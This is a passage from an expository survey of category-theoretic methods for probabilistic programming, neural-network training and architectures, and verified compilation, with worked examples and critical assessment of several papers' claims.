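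Free choice also satisfies the axioms. Here an arrow specifies which outputs are possible for each input, always at least one, but not their probabilities. So chance and free choice each have a Markov category. The difficulty is finding a single Markov category that contains both.

### Programs that handle functions as data

Most models need real numbers as well as finite sets. One cannot assign a sensible probability to every set of real numbers, so ordinary probability theory assigns probabilities only to a family of well-behaved sets, called measurable sets. A function is measurable if, for every measurable set of outputs, the inputs that map into it form a measurable set.

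This works until a program treats functions as data. *A Convenient Category for Higher-Order Probability Theory* (Heunen, Kammar and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in Anglican, a programming language for statistical models. The program draws a random slope and intercept, builds the straight line they define, and adjusts the probabilities to fit five noisy observations. The result is a distribution over functions. Straight lines alone would cause no trouble, since the program could store the slope and intercept instead, but Anglican lets programmers use any function this way.

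Consider the set of all measurable functions from real numbers to real numbers. Robert Aumann proved in 1961 that, however one chooses its measurable subsets, the operation that takes a function f and a number r and returns f(r) is not measurable. So if a program applies a random function to a random number, the probability that the result exceeds 10 may be undefined. According to *Semantics for probabilistic programming* (2016), earlier work avoided this problem by excluding functions as data or allowing only discrete distributions.

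Heunen and colleagues change the starting point. Instead of saying which subsets of X are measurable, they say which functions from the real numbers to X count as random elements of X. The idea is that all randomness comes from drawing one real number r, and a random element α turns r into a value α(r). A set with such a collection of functions is a quasi-Borel space if the collection meets three conditions:

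- every constant function belongs to it;
- if α belongs to it and h is a measurable function on the real numbers, then α ∘ h belongs to it;
- if one cuts the real line into countably many measurable pieces and uses a different random element on each piece, the combined function belongs to it.

An arrow from X to Y is a function that turns random elements of X into random elements of Y. A probability distribution on X is a random element α together with an ordinary distribution for r.

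Functions no longer cause a problem. Heunen and colleagues count α as a random function from X to Y if the map (r, x) ↦ α(r)(x), with r and x as joint inputs, is an arrow. Applying a random function α to a random argument β gives r ↦ α(r)(β(r)). To compute this, we form the pair (r, β(r)), which is a random element, and then apply the arrow from the definition. Arrows preserve random elements, so the result is a random element of Y and its probabilities are well defined. Category theorists call the category cartesian closed because it has such function spaces. Category theory thus identifies exactly which property measurable spaces lack and a replacement must have.

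*Probabilistic Programming Semantics for Name Generation* (2020) notes that the old and new theories agree on standard Borel spaces, which include the real numbers and all countable sets. Ordinary models therefore lose nothing in the new theory. *Quasi-Measurable Spaces* (2021) drops the third condition and allows sources of randomness other than the real line.

Running the regression program requires an inference algorithm, which computes or approximates the distribution of the unknown function given the observations. Proving the algorithm correct means proving that it agrees with the statistical model, which requires a definition of the distribution it should produce. Quasi-Borel spaces provide that definition. Adam Ścibior, Ohad Kammar and colleagues used them to prove inference algorithms correct in *Denotational Validation of Higher-order Bayesian Inference* (2017). *Formal verification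 of higher-order probabilistic programs* (2018) bases a verification method on the same spaces.

### Why chance and free choice do not combine

Suppose an opponent calls heads or tails, trying to match a fair coin. If the opponent calls before the flip, the probability of a match is exactly 1/2 for either call or any random mixture of the two. If they call after seeing the coin, they can make that probability anything from 0 to 1. So if a match stands for a system failure, we can guarantee a failure probability of at most 1/2 only when the opponent must call before the flip. Random inspections are similarly much less useful against someone who knows the schedule.

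Now write the game as a program with three steps: flip the coin, make the call, compare. The call does not take the result of the flip as an input. In a string diagram the two steps are boxes with no wire between them, so one can slide them past each other, and in any Markov category both orders give the same arrow. A semantics that assigns 1/2 to one order and the whole range from 0 to 1 to the other therefore cannot be a Markov category. (Markov decision processes, the standard models that mix choice with chance, let each choice depend on earlier random outcomes.)

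The same difficulty appears if we try to combine the monads. Let D be the monad of probability distributions and P the monad of sets of possible outcomes. We would like P(D(X)), the sets of distributions on X, to form a monad. To flatten two layers, P(D(P(D(X)))), we have to swap the D and the P in the middle. A distributive law is a natural transformation from D(P(X)) to P(D(X)) that makes this swap and is compatible with the wrapping and flattening maps of both monads. Daniele Varacca and Glynn Winskel proved that no distributive law exists for these two monads, according to *A Trustful Monad for Axiomatic Reasoning with Probability and Nondeterminism* (Affeldt, Garrigue and colleagues, 2020).

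A short argument that goes back to Gordon Plotkin shows why. Suppose a fair coin flip selects either the set {a, b} or the set {c, d}. A distributive law would turn this into some set S of distributions on the four outcomes. By naturality, relabeling the outcomes before applying the law must give the same result as relabeling them afterward.

1. Relabel c as a, and d as b. Both sets become {a, b}, so the coin no longer matters, and S must become the set containing just "certainly a" and "certainly b". Every distribution in S therefore puts all its probability on {a, c} or all of it on {b, d}.
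2. Relabel d as a, and c as b, instead. By the same reasoning, every distribution in S puts all its probability on {a, d} or all of it on {b, c}. Together with step 1, this means that each distribution in S gives a single outcome probability 1.
3. Relabel b as a, and d as c. The sets become {a} and {c}, which leave nothing to choose, so S must become the single distribution "a or c with probability 1/2 each". But relabelling cannot turn a certain outcome into an uncertain one.

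The steps contradict each other, so there is no such law. Zwart and Marsden generalise Plotkin's argument to large classes of monads in *No-Go Theorems for Distributive Laws* (2020), and their theorems cover all previously known negative results. They describe monads by algebraic equations and find the equations that cause the conflict, a method they introduced in *Don't Try This at Home* (2018).

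Convex sets of distributions, which contain every mixture of their members, do form a monad, so one can still combine the two effects by using only these sets. The order of steps then matters. For example, the coin game gives either 1/2 or the whole range, depending on when the opponent calls.

Liell-Cock and Staton (2024), in *Compositional imprecise probability*, explain that the conflict does not depend on the choice of monad. Write t + u for "flip a fair coin, then do t or u", and t ⊕ u for "choose freely between t and u". We would like both operations to be symmetric, and t + t and t ⊕ t to equal t, since a choice between identical options is no choice. We would also like to reorder independent steps:

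(s ⊕ t) + (u ⊕ v) = (s + u) ⊕ (t + v).

From these laws it follows that

t ⊕ u = (t ⊕ u) + (t ⊕ u)

= (t ⊕ u) + (u ⊕ t)

= (t + u) ⊕ (u + t)

= (t + u) ⊕ (t + u)

= t + u.

A free choice would then be the same as a fair coin, and an attacker could do no more harm than chance. The third line comes from reordering the coin game. If t means "match" and u means "no match", the second line is the game with the coin flipped first and the third line is the game with the call made first. In every earlier approach, at least one law fails. The reordering law fails for convex sets, and t + t = t fails for another construction, indexed valuations.

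### Naming the unknown choices

Liell-Cock and Staton keep all the laws, though they modify one. They observe that the program "flip, then call" is ambiguous, because the opponent could make either one call that applies however the coin lands or a separate call for each result. They remove the ambiguity by naming every unknown choice.

If the opponent cannot see the coin, there is one choice, *a*, which is either heads or tails. The probability of a match is 1/2 for each value of *a*, and moving the call before or after the flip makes no difference. If the opponent can see the coin, the programmer writes two choices, a₁ for use when the coin shows heads and a₂ for use when it shows tails. There are then four cases:

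| a₁ | a₂ | Probability of a match |
|---|---|---|
| heads | tails | 1 |
| heads | heads | 1/2 |
| tails | tails | 1/2 |
| tails | heads | 0 |

The opponent can reach every probability from 0 to 1 by mixing these cases. The names now record the information that used to depend on the order of the steps.

In general, the meaning of a program with a set of names A is a function that takes a value for each name and returns a probability distribution on the outcomes. The repair works because only chance remains once the names have values, and chance satisfies all the laws. One recovers the convex set of distributions by drawing the names' values from every possible distribution and collecting the results.

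Two people may write separate components and both use the name *a* for unrelated choices. If we join the components carelessly, the theory will treat the two choices as one, and the resulting range may be too narrow. Liell-Cock and Staton therefore label every arrow with a grade, which records the unknown choices the arrow depends on. An arrow from X to Y with grade γ is a random process from γ ⊗ X to Y, so the unknown choices are an extra input. Composing arrows with grades γ and ε gives an arrow with grade γ ⊗ ε, which keeps the two sets of choices separate. We can rename the choices or add unused ones as long as every original combination of values remains reachable, because the set of possible distributions then stays the same.

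The resulting structure is a graded version of a Markov category, and it has two main properties. Let R(f) be the summary of f that gives a convex set of distributions for each input and forgets the names. Then

R(g ∘ f) ⊆ R(g) ∘ R(f).

Composing first and then summarising gives a range that is never wider, and sometimes narrower, than composing the summaries. In the coin game with one name, the first method gives exactly 1/2, while the second gives the whole range from 0 to 1. Composing the summaries is therefore sound but not exact, like multiplying Lipschitz constants.

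Their other theorem shows that the theory cannot treat more programs as equal without losing the laws or the connection with convex sets. For example, "match if *a* is heads, otherwise no match" and the same program with heads and tails exchanged can each produce a match with any probability from 0 to 1, but they are not interchangeable within a larger program. If the larger program flips a separate fair coin and runs the original on either result, the probability of a match can still be anything from 0 to 1. If it runs the original on heads and the exchanged version on tails, the probability is exactly 1/2. For the same reason, ⊕ is now symmetric only if one also exchanges the two values of its name everywhere, which blocks the second step in the derivation above.

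### What the repair costs

The modeller has to decide who can see what, so the narrower bounds are only as reliable as the modeller's knowledge of the attacker. If a real attacker can observe the coin and the modeller uses a single name, the theory will give a worst-case probability of 1/2 when the true one is 1, and nothing in the mathematics will reveal the mistake. Using convex sets, with the coin flipped first, would give bounds that include the true worst case but are too wide to be useful.

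Finding the worst case may also require a lot of computation. It always occurs at a definite combination of values, so one need not search the mixtures. But each two-valued choice doubles the number of combinations, so 30 such choices give more than a billion.

The theory covers only finite sets of outcomes and has no loops or functions as data, so it does not yet include what quasi-Borel spaces provide. Liell-Cock and Staton suggest that the two approaches might be combined, since both describe randomness through random elements. Baez quotes the plan of a Safeguarded AI project led by Kammar, which aims to develop a calculus based on quasi-Borel spaces and connect it with other formalisms such as imprecise probability.

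Each unknown choice is also new every time, so a program cannot learn an opponent's habits by observing them repeatedly. Liell-Cock and Staton leave open how to do statistical inference in such a language. *Graded String Diagrams with Applications in Probabilistic Reasoning* (Sarkis and Zanasi, 2025) takes a step towards this by giving axioms for string diagrams that represent programs with chance, free choice and conditioning on observations.

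Much of the repair can be understood without category theory, since distributions that depend on an unknown parameter are familiar in statistics. Category theory contributes the rule for composing the grades and the theorem that no simpler theory of the same kind is sufficient.

### Implementations and machine-checked proofs

Proofs about programs that combine chance and choice are easy to get wrong. In 2011 Jeremy Gibbons and Ralf Hinze proposed a set of laws for such programs. Other researchers later found that these made all probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 indistinguishable, so the laws could be used to "prove" that a failure with probability 0.001 has probability 0.999. Gibbons and Hinze's own results did not rely on the faulty combination.

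Affeldt and colleagues removed the law responsible and used convex sets of distributions to build a model of the remaining laws in the proof assistant Rocq. Because the remaining laws all hold in this model, they cannot lead to the same collapse. Affeldt and colleagues then proved one half of the coin game from these laws. A program that flips a coin with any bias, then makes a free choice and reports whether the two agree, is equal to a program that just makes a free choice. They also checked a solution of the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant picks one of three doors and may switch after the host opens another. The Rocq proofs are about small programs in a mathematical model where the order of steps still matters.

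The bibliography of *Formalization of Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL* (2024) lists two works by Hirata, Minamide and Sato, who developed a program logic and then semantic foundations in the proof assistant Isabelle for programs that pass functions as data. Languages such as Anglican already run these programs, but running a program does not prove anything about it. Liell-Cock and Staton report neither an implementation nor a machine-checked proof of their theory. An implementation would need an algorithm to work out the grades automatically, which they leave to future work.

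## Theorems on neural networks and their training

The theorems discussed so far concern systems that somebody has already designed. A neural network gets most of its behaviour from training, which adjusts the numbers inside it, called weights, until its outputs are close to the desired ones. Category theorists have proved results about how training composes, and have described network architectures, which are the ways layers are connected and share weights.

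### One training step as a lens

A layer is a function f from P × A to B, where P is the set of possible weights, A the set of inputs and B the set of outputs. If a second layer g has weights in Q, the two layers together compute g(q, f(p, a)) and have weights in Q × P. Functions with weights therefore form a category, called Para.

Training also requires a map back. Cruttwell and colleagues define a parametric lens as a forward map f, as above, with a backward map from P × A × B′ to P′ × A′. The backward map takes the weights, the input and a correction to the output, and returns a correction to the weights and a correction to the input. For smooth functions, it is the reverse derivative

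R[f](x, v) = Jᵀv,

where x now stands for the weights and the input together, J is the matrix of partial derivatives of f at x, and Jᵀ is J with rows and columns exchanged.

A network with a single weight w predicts wx from an input x. Its backward map turns a correction v into xv for the weight and wv for the input. Suppose w = 2, x = 3, the target is 5, and the loss, which measures the error, is half the squared difference between prediction and target. One training step then goes as follows.

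1. The prediction is 2 × 3 = 6 and the loss is 0.5.
2. The backward map of the loss, given the number 1, returns prediction minus target, which is 1.
3. The backward map of the network returns 3 × 1 = 3 for the weight and 2 × 1 = 2 for the input.
4. With step size 0.1, the new weight is 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.7.

The new prediction is 5.1, and the loss has fallen to 0.005.

This step did not use the correction to the input. It is needed if x is itself the output of an earlier layer, say x = uz with weight u = 1.5 and input z = 2. The backward map of that layer turns the correction 2 into 2 × 2 = 4 for u. Differentiating the loss directly gives the same number, (6 − 5) × w × z = 4. In general, the chain rule for reverse derivatives is

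R[g ∘ f](x, v) = R[f](x, R[g](f(x), v)),

which is exactly the formula for the put map of a composite lens. So the map from f to the pair (f, R[f]) is a functor, and backpropagation, the standard method for computing these corrections, is composition of lenses.

Cruttwell and colleagues express the other parts of training in the same way, including the loss, the step size and the optimiser, which turns corrections into new weights. An earlier version of their work, *Categorical Foundations of Gradient-Based Learning* (2021), used the same design. It also covers deep dreaming, which keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input. In the example, deep dreaming would change x from 3 to 3 − 0.1 × 2 = 2.8.

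### Training the whole and training the parts

Fong, Spivak and Tuyéras (2017), in *Backprop as Functor*, show that knowing how two learning algorithms each update their own weights is not enough to combine them. A training example for the whole network provides an input for the first layer and a target for the second, but no target for the first. They therefore give each learner a request function that returns a target for the layer before it.

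When the error function is half the squared error, the requested value is the old input minus its correction, which is 3 − 2 = 1 in the two-layer example. Training the first layer alone with input 2 and target 1 gives an output of 3, an error of 2, and a gradient for u of 2 × 2 = 4, as before.

"Backprop as Functor" proves that, for gradient descent, turning each layer into a learner and then composing the learners gives the same result as composing the layers first and then turning the result into a learner. The theorem requires an error function e(x, y) whose derivative with respect to the prediction x is, for every fixed x, an invertible function of the target y. The squared error meets this condition, but the absolute error does not, because its derivative takes only the values 1 and −1 and so does not determine the target. Parametric lenses do not need the condition because they pass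 back corrections instead of targets.

Fong and colleagues acknowledge that the result is to some extent well known, since it is why backpropagation is fast. Their version also lets one cut a network into arbitrary sub-networks, not only layers.

The theorem does not establish whether training helps. In the example, changing w alone to 1.7 gives the prediction 5.1, and changing u alone to 1.5 − 0.1 × 4 = 1.1 gives 4.4. Both are closer to 5 than the original 6. But gradient descent changes both weights at once, and the prediction becomes 1.7 × 1.1 × 2 = 3.74. The loss rises from 0.5 to about 0.79, even though the updates compose exactly as in the theorem. The requested value 1 was not a good target either, because with w = 2 the input that yields 5 is 2.5. Fong and colleagues acknowledge that an update need not improve the fit.

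The categorical version extends to learners without real numbers. Cruttwell and colleagues list seven axioms for reverse derivatives and show that the update step uses only the first five. Boolean circuits satisfy these axioms, with AND as multiplication and XOR as addition modulo 2. Suppose a circuit with weight p and input a computes p AND a, where p = 1, a = 1 and the target is 0. The output is 1, so the error is 1 XOR 0 = 1. The backward map multiplies this error by the input, as it does for the product wx, and gives a correction of 1 to the weight. Adding the correction modulo 2 changes p to 0, which makes the output correct. Small steps could not produce this change because a Boolean weight has no values between 0 and 1.

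### Correctness of automatic differentiation

Even specialists make mistakes when they write backward maps by hand. Cruttwell and colleagues' formula for the backward map of the squared error has its two signs swapped. With that formula, the step above would have moved w from 2 to 2.3, away from the correct value. Engineers rarely write these maps by hand, because deep learning software uses automatic differentiation, which turns a program that computes a function into one that also computes its derivative.

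The simplest method, forward mode, replaces every number by a pair, the number and its rate of change. Pairs multiply by the rule

(x, x′) · (y, y′) = (xy, x′y + xy′).

To find how the prediction wx depends on w, we start with (2, 1) for w and (3, 0) for x, and get (6, 3), so the prediction is 6 and its derivative is 3. Forward mode needs a separate pass for each weight, so a network with a million weights would need a million passes. Reverse mode, which includes backpropagation, computes all the derivatives of a single loss in one backward pass. But the usual implementations are complicated, because they record the forward computation and then replay it in reverse.

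Elliott (2018), in *The Simple Essence of Automatic Differentiation*, derives a general algorithm from a short specification. By changing how the algorithm represents derivatives, he obtains two reverse-mode algorithms that neither record the computation nor modify stored values. He calls them "correct by construction" because each is derived from the specification on paper. Programmers use the algorithms through a compiler plugin, but the derivations do not cover the plugin's code.

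As with probability, correctness is harder to prove for languages that treat functions as data, because the proof needs a definition of "smooth" for functions that take other functions as inputs. *Correctness of Automatic Differentiation via Diffeologies and Categorical Gluing* (Huot, Staton and Vákár, 2020) uses diffeological spaces. These resemble quasi-Borel spaces, but a diffeological space specifies which functions from regions of Euclidean space into a set X count as smooth.

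They describe their proof as essentially a logical relations argument. The argument relates each smooth curve of numbers to the same curve paired with its derivative. Two functions are then related if they turn related inputs into related outputs. One checks that every construct of the language preserves the relation, and by induction every program does too. For a program from numbers to numbers, this means the transformed program computes the true derivative, even if the original program uses functions as data along the way.

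This proof covers forward mode, and Huot and colleagues only sketch how to extend it to other methods. Matthijs Vákár and Tom Smeding later developed a method called CHAD. Gavranović and colleagues also cite work by Fernando Nunes and Vákár on differentiating programs that use lists and other structured data.

The proof by Huot and colleagues takes the derivatives of the basic operations as given. In practice some basic operations have none. The function max(x, 0) has a corner at 0, and the rule that Cruttwell and colleagues give for it treats the derivative there as 0. Now consider

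max(x, 0) − max(−x, 0).

This equals x, so its derivative is 1 everywhere. But if we apply the rule to each part, we get 0 at x = 0. The only error is assuming that the parts have derivatives there. The theorem is also about exact real numbers, whereas computers round. Machine-checked proofs about training code are a separate matter, and they have to deal with actual programs.

### Layers that respect a symmetry

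An architecture can guarantee some properties of a network before training. Suppose a network marks which pixels of an image belong to a road. If we shift the image by ten pixels, the marks should shift by ten pixels too. This property is called equivariance, and researchers in geometric deep learning use group theory to find the layers that have it.

Gavranović and colleagues describe such layers with monads. Let G be a group of transformations, such as shifts, and let the functor M send a set X to the set of pairs G × X. It becomes a monad with η(x) = (e, x), where e is the transformation that changes nothing, and μ(g, h, x) = (gh, x). An algebra for a monad M is a set A with a map *a* from M(A) to A such that

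a(η(x)) = x and a ∘ μ = a ∘ M(a).

If we write g · x for a(g, x), these equations become e · x = x and (gh) · x = g · (h · x). So an algebra for this monad is exactly a way for the group to act on a set. A homomorphism from one algebra to another, with structure map b, is a function f such that f ∘ a = b ∘ M(f). Here this gives

f(g · x) = g · f(x),

which is equivariance.

The smallest example is an image with two pixels, where the only transformation besides e is the swap. A linear layer sends (x₁, x₂) to (ax₁ + bx₂, cx₁ + dx₂), so it has four weights. Swapping the pixels first and then applying the layer gives

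(bx₁ + ax₂, dx₁ + cx₂),

and applying the layer first and then swapping gives

(cx₁ + dx₂, ax₁ + bx₂).

These must agree for all x₁ and x₂, so c = b and d = a. The matrix of the layer is therefore

[[a, b], [b, a]],

and every matrix of this form works. With a = 3 and b = 1, for example, the layer sends (1, 5) to (8, 16) and (5, 1) to (16, 8).

The symmetry has reduced four weights to two. The same argument, applied to shifts of a ring of 1,000 pixels, reduces a million weights to 1,000 and gives the convolutional layer that image networks have used for decades. Homomorphisms compose, so a stack of equivariant layers is equivariant. It stays equivariant if the same function, such as max(x, 0), is applied to every pixel between layers, because this commutes with moving the pixels.

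The equivariance guarantee holds for all weights, so neither bad data nor interrupted training can break it. But it covers only how outputs for related inputs compare. An equivariant network could still miss the road in every image. The theorem also applies to a grid whose edges join up, so that what leaves on the left comes back on the right, whereas an object near the edge of a camera image can move out of view.

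Gavranović and colleagues also mention making a network ignore membership of a protected class. Suppose a network scores loan applicants and takes their sex as an input. If the network is invariant under exchanging the two values of that input, then changing an applicant's recorded sex never changes the score, whatever the network's weights. The network may still treat men and women differently on average, because other inputs, such as occupation, are correlated with sex. Gavranović and colleagues therefore claim only that invariance deals "at least partially" with unfairness.

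### Recurrent networks as folds

Many operations in computing cannot be undone, unlike the elements of a group. Gavranović and colleagues therefore drop the monad's unit and multiplication maps and use algebras for a plain functor, which don't have to satisfy any equations.

For lists with entries from a set A, the functor sends X to 1 + A × X, where 1 is a set with one element and + means "either one or the other". An algebra is then a set X with a starting value r₀ in X and a function r₁ from A × X to X. Lists themselves form an algebra, in which r₀ is the empty list and r₁ attaches an entry to the front. A homomorphism f from lists to another algebra must satisfy

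f(empty list) = r₀

f(h followed by t) = r₁(h, f(t)).

Exactly one function does, and programmers call it a fold. With r₀ = 0 and r₁(h, s) = h + s, the fold sums the list.

If r₁ has weights, the fold is a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one entry at a time and keeps a running state. For example, let r₀ = 0 and r₁(h, s) = h + ps with a single weight p = 0.5. The fold starts from the end of the list 1, 2, 4, so the state is first 4, then 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4, and finally 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.

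The network uses the same weight p at every step. In Para this does not follow automatically, because composing two functions with weights gives a function with two independent sets of weights. The two sides of the homomorphism equation therefore do not match, since one side has a weight p for the whole list and the other has a weight q for the first entry and p for the rest. The map that copies p into both places reconciles them. Gavranović and colleagues prove that, for the monads they consider, the more general kind of algebra that allows such reconciling maps always comes with operations for copying and discarding weights. They see this as a derivation of weight sharing, which engineers had introduced by hand. They conjecture but do not prove a more general statement about how the description of a single step determines the whole unrolled network.

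Copying also explains how to train the shared weight. The backward map of copying is addition, so the corrections from all the steps add up. The output above, 1 + 2p + 4p², has derivative 6 at p = 0.5. Of this, the use of p at the first entry contributes 4, the use at the second contributes 0.5 × 4 = 2, and the use at the last contributes nothing because the state there is still 0.

The same method yields networks that process trees and networks that behave as automata, producing an output at each step. Gavranović and colleagues call the equations for folds a generalisation of equivariance, but these equations restrict a network much less. Equivariance to swapping pixels rules out most linear layers. If a fold's state can be a whole list, however, the fold can rebuild its input, and a final layer can then compute any function of it. In a practical network, only the limited size of the state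 and the limited power of the final layer prevent this.

### Known architectures in a new language

Convolutional and recurrent networks were in wide use long before anyone derived them from algebras. Group theory was already enough to derive convolutional networks, and Gavranović and colleagues credit a 2015 essay by Christopher Olah with conjecturing the connection between folds and recurrent networks. This raises the question of what the categorical account adds.

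In *Categorical Deep Learning*, the slides for a talk, Gavranović (2024) concedes that restating equivariance as a homomorphism is "in many ways, a trivial step", but argues that it generalises in the right direction. The definition of the monad G × X never uses inverses, so G can be any collection of operations that compose and include one that does nothing. Dropping the monad as well leads to lists, trees and automata, which group theory cannot describe and which matter if a network is to follow an algorithm.

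This is a good answer to the charge that the framework only renames group theory, but a weaker one to the charge that it re-derives what engineers already had, because the networks for lists, trees and automata were known too. A theory of architectures should also lead to new ones that work better, and experiments are needed to show whether this one does. Gavranović himself notes one reason for doubt. The approach assumes that designers should build structure into a network, and he says the attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, challenges this assumption.

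The connection with safety is so far a hope. Gavranović and colleagues hypothesise that networks could learn "verifiably correct logical argument, or code", and they believe their approach is the right path to verifiable AI, but they prove no theorem to support this.

### Networks built from logical laws

Nye (2025) claims in the abstract of *Categorical Construction of Logically Verifiable Neural Architectures* that the paper's construction makes logical violations "mathematically impossible" and that every logically constrained network arises from it in a unique way.

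The construction starts from a Lawvere theory, a category that describes a kind of algebra. Its objects are the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and an arrow from n to 1 is an operation with n inputs. In the theory of classical logic, AND and OR are arrows from 2 to 1, and NOT is an arrow from 1 to 1. The laws of logic are equations between composites of these arrows. For example, one of De Morgan's laws equates "AND, then NOT" with "NOT on each input, then OR".

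To build a network, Nye replaces each operation by a differentiable function with weights, connects these functions according to a chosen formula, and requires the weights to satisfy the equations. With σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which always lies strictly between 0 and 1, the operations are

AND(x, y) = σ(β(x + y − 1.5))

OR(x, y) = σ(β(x + y − 0.5))

NOT(x) = σ(β(1 − 2x)).

The number β controls how sharply each function switches between values near 0 (false) and values near 1 (true). The method applies to logics with finitely many operations and axioms, which include modal and many-valued logics but not full first-order logic.

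The correspondence theorem is much weaker than it sounds. Nye defines a network as "structurally logical" if its layers implement the operations of the theory and its weights satisfy the constraints derived from the axioms. The theorem states that every structurally logical network comes from a model of the theory in Para. But such a model also consists of a function with weights for each operation, subject to the same constraints. The proof constructs the model from the layers and then the layers from the model. The theorem does not show that every network that reasons correctly has this form.

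A further problem is that no continuous functions on the interval from 0 to 1 satisfy all the laws of classical logic exactly. Negation sends 0 to 1 and 1 to 0, so if it is continuous, some value c in between equals its own negation. The laws "c AND c = c" and "c AND NOT c = 0" then imply c = 0, while "c OR c = c" and "c OR NOT c = 1" imply c = 1. Nye's functions violate the laws even for inputs of exactly 0 and 1. For example, 0 AND 0 should be 0, but σ never reaches 0. If the constraints are exact equations, no network made of these functions is structurally logical for classical logic, so the theorem is vacuously true.

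The guarantee that remains is approximate. For inputs of 0 and 1, Nye proves that a single AND is wrong by at most 1/(1 + e^(β/2)), which is 0.0067 for β = 10. For two formulas of depth d that the laws make equal, the outputs differ by at most

C · (β√2/4)ᵈ · e^(−αβ),

where C is an unspecified constant and α is at least 0.5. With β = 10, d = 10 and α = 0.5, this is about 2,000 times C. Since no two outputs can differ by more than 1, the bound is useless there unless C is tiny. Like other products of Lipschitz constants, it becomes looser with depth. The functions themselves behave better than the bound suggests, because they push values back towards 0 and 1. If we start from 1 and keep taking the AND of the result with itself, the value settles at about 0.992.

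Raising β to 100 makes the bound less than a millionth of C. But then the derivative of AND at the input (1, 1) is about 2 × 10⁻²⁰, so almost no gradient passes back through it during training. Nye suggests starting with a small β and raising it gradually. The paper contains no experiments testing this.

Other inputs have no such guarantee, and a network that interprets sensor data will produce them. If the network gives "there is an obstacle" the value 0.7 and β = 10, then "there is an obstacle and there is an obstacle" has the value σ(−1), or about 0.27, so repeating a probably true statement makes it probably false.

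Nye also proposes combining logical laws with symmetries through a distributive law between the two monads. Such a law exists because a transformation can act on a formula by acting on each variable in it. There is no such law for chance and free choice. The paper sketches one example, a network for graphs, but does not build it.

Even a perfect version of the construction would guarantee only that the network evaluates formulas correctly. Nye proves that a network built from a theory can express exactly the functions definable in that theory, and presents this restriction as protection against learning invalid rules. The restriction offers little protection in classical logic, because AND, OR and NOT can together express every truth table. "Brake if there is an obstacle" and "brake if there is no obstacle" are both well-formed formulas, and a network could evaluate either without violating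 any law of logic.

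## Machine-checked proofs: category theory inside verified software

Most of the theorems discussed so far have proofs only on paper, where a swapped sign or assumption can go unnoticed. Proof assistants catch such mistakes, and several projects have used categorical ideas to organise machine-checked proofs that are far too long to check by hand. Nearly all of these projects concern compilers, concurrent programs or encryption schemes rather than AI systems.

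### Proofs, programs and arrows

The proof assistants Rocq and Lean treat proofs as programs. Haskell Curry and William Howard observed that one can read a proposition as a type whose elements are its proofs. A proof of "A and B" is a pair of a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. The function that takes a pair and returns its first element therefore proves that "A and B" implies A. The core of Rocq or Lean checks a proof by checking that the program has the type corresponding to the proposition.

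Joachim Lambek added categories to this correspondence. Propositions (types) become objects, and proofs (programs) become arrows. "And" becomes a product of objects and "implies" becomes a function space, so the matching categories are the cartesian closed ones, such as the category of quasi-Borel spaces. The same fact can then be stated in three ways. In logic, "A and B imply C" is equivalent to "A implies that B implies C". In programming, a function of two arguments can take them one at a time. In a category, arrows from A × B to C correspond to arrows from A to the space of functions from B to C.

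Logicians use categories to study the logics of Rocq and Lean, for example to show that a logic cannot prove a contradiction. But the trusted core of each of these proof assistants is a type checker that contains no category theory. Isabelle does not rely on the correspondence between proofs and programs. Its core stores theorems in a protected data type, and the only way to create an element of that type is to apply the rules of logic.

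A program that serves as a proof must terminate, because otherwise a function that calls itself forever could count as a proof of anything. Real programs can loop forever, crash and overwrite memory, so before proving anything about them, researchers must build a mathematical model of their behaviour inside the proof assistant. Most of the category theory in verified software is in these models.

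### Compiling modules separately

CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the compiled program behaves like its source. *Compositional CompCert* (2015) points out that the original proof covers only whole programs. Most real programs consist of modules compiled separately and then linked, often with libraries written in assembly language. A theorem about one module must describe how the module interacts with others, and compilation changes the form of this interaction.

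Koenig and Shao (2021) give a small example in *CompCertO*. One C file defines mult(n, p), which returns n × p, and another defines sqr(n), which calls mult(n, n). When someone calls sqr(3), the second file calls mult(3, 3), receives 9 and returns it. The compiled version has no function arguments, only registers and a stack. The code for sqr copies 3 from the register ebx to ecx and jumps to mult. When control comes back, 9 is in the register eax, and the code jumps to the return address on the stack.

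To relate the two versions, Koenig and Shao define a simulation convention, which matches the questions (calls) and answers (returns) of one version with those of the other. In this example, the convention requires the arguments to be in ebx and ecx, the result to be in eax, and the code to return to the address that was on the stack when the call arrived. The simulations described earlier for Moore machines compared two models with the same inputs and outputs, but a simulation convention also covers pairs of models whose inputs and outputs differ.

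A compiler works in many passes, each with its own convention. Composing these conventions gives a long chain that depends on the exact sequence of passes. Ling Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Fully Composable and Adequate Verified Compilation with Direct Refinements between Open Modules*, show why such a chain is inconvenient. In their example, a client written in C calls a server written by hand in assembly to encrypt the number 11. The server XORs it with the key 42, which gives 33, and passes the result back by calling a function in the client. Because only the client has gone through the compiler, joining the two proofs along the chain would require someone to invent a version of the server for every intermediate stage.

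Ling Zhang and her colleagues therefore want one direct relation between C and assembly. Write A ≤ B if B correctly implements A, A ⊕ B for two modules that can call each other, and a + b for linked assembly code. They require

- if A ≤ B and B ≤ C, then A ≤ C;
- if A ≤ A′ and B ≤ B′, then A ⊕ B ≤ A′ ⊕ B′;
- Asm(a) ⊕ Asm(b) ≤ Asm(a + b), where Asm(a) is the behaviour of the assembly module a.

The last condition connects the model to the code that programmers link. According to Zhang and colleagues, Compositional CompCert does not meet this condition because it describes even assembly modules in terms of C function calls.

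The main difficulty is memory. While the server waits for the client's function to finish, the server's return address is on the stack, and the client must not overwrite it. Each compiler pass relies on some such assumption about outside calls. The weakest, ext, applies when the source and the target lay out memory the same way. The next, inj, allows the layout to change. The strongest, injp, also assumes that outside calls do not change private memory, meaning source locations with no counterpart in the target and target locations with no counterpart in the source.

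Zhang and colleagues prove that two uses of injp in succession are equivalent to one. The proof must construct the memory of an intermediate program, given only the memories of the source and the target after an outside call. They copy public values from the source and leave private ones as they were. With this result and some simpler rules, a chain of assumptions collapses. For example,

injp · ext · inj · injp → injp · inj · injp → injp.

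By applying such rules to all 19 passes from Clight, a simplified form of C, they obtain a single convention between C and assembly.

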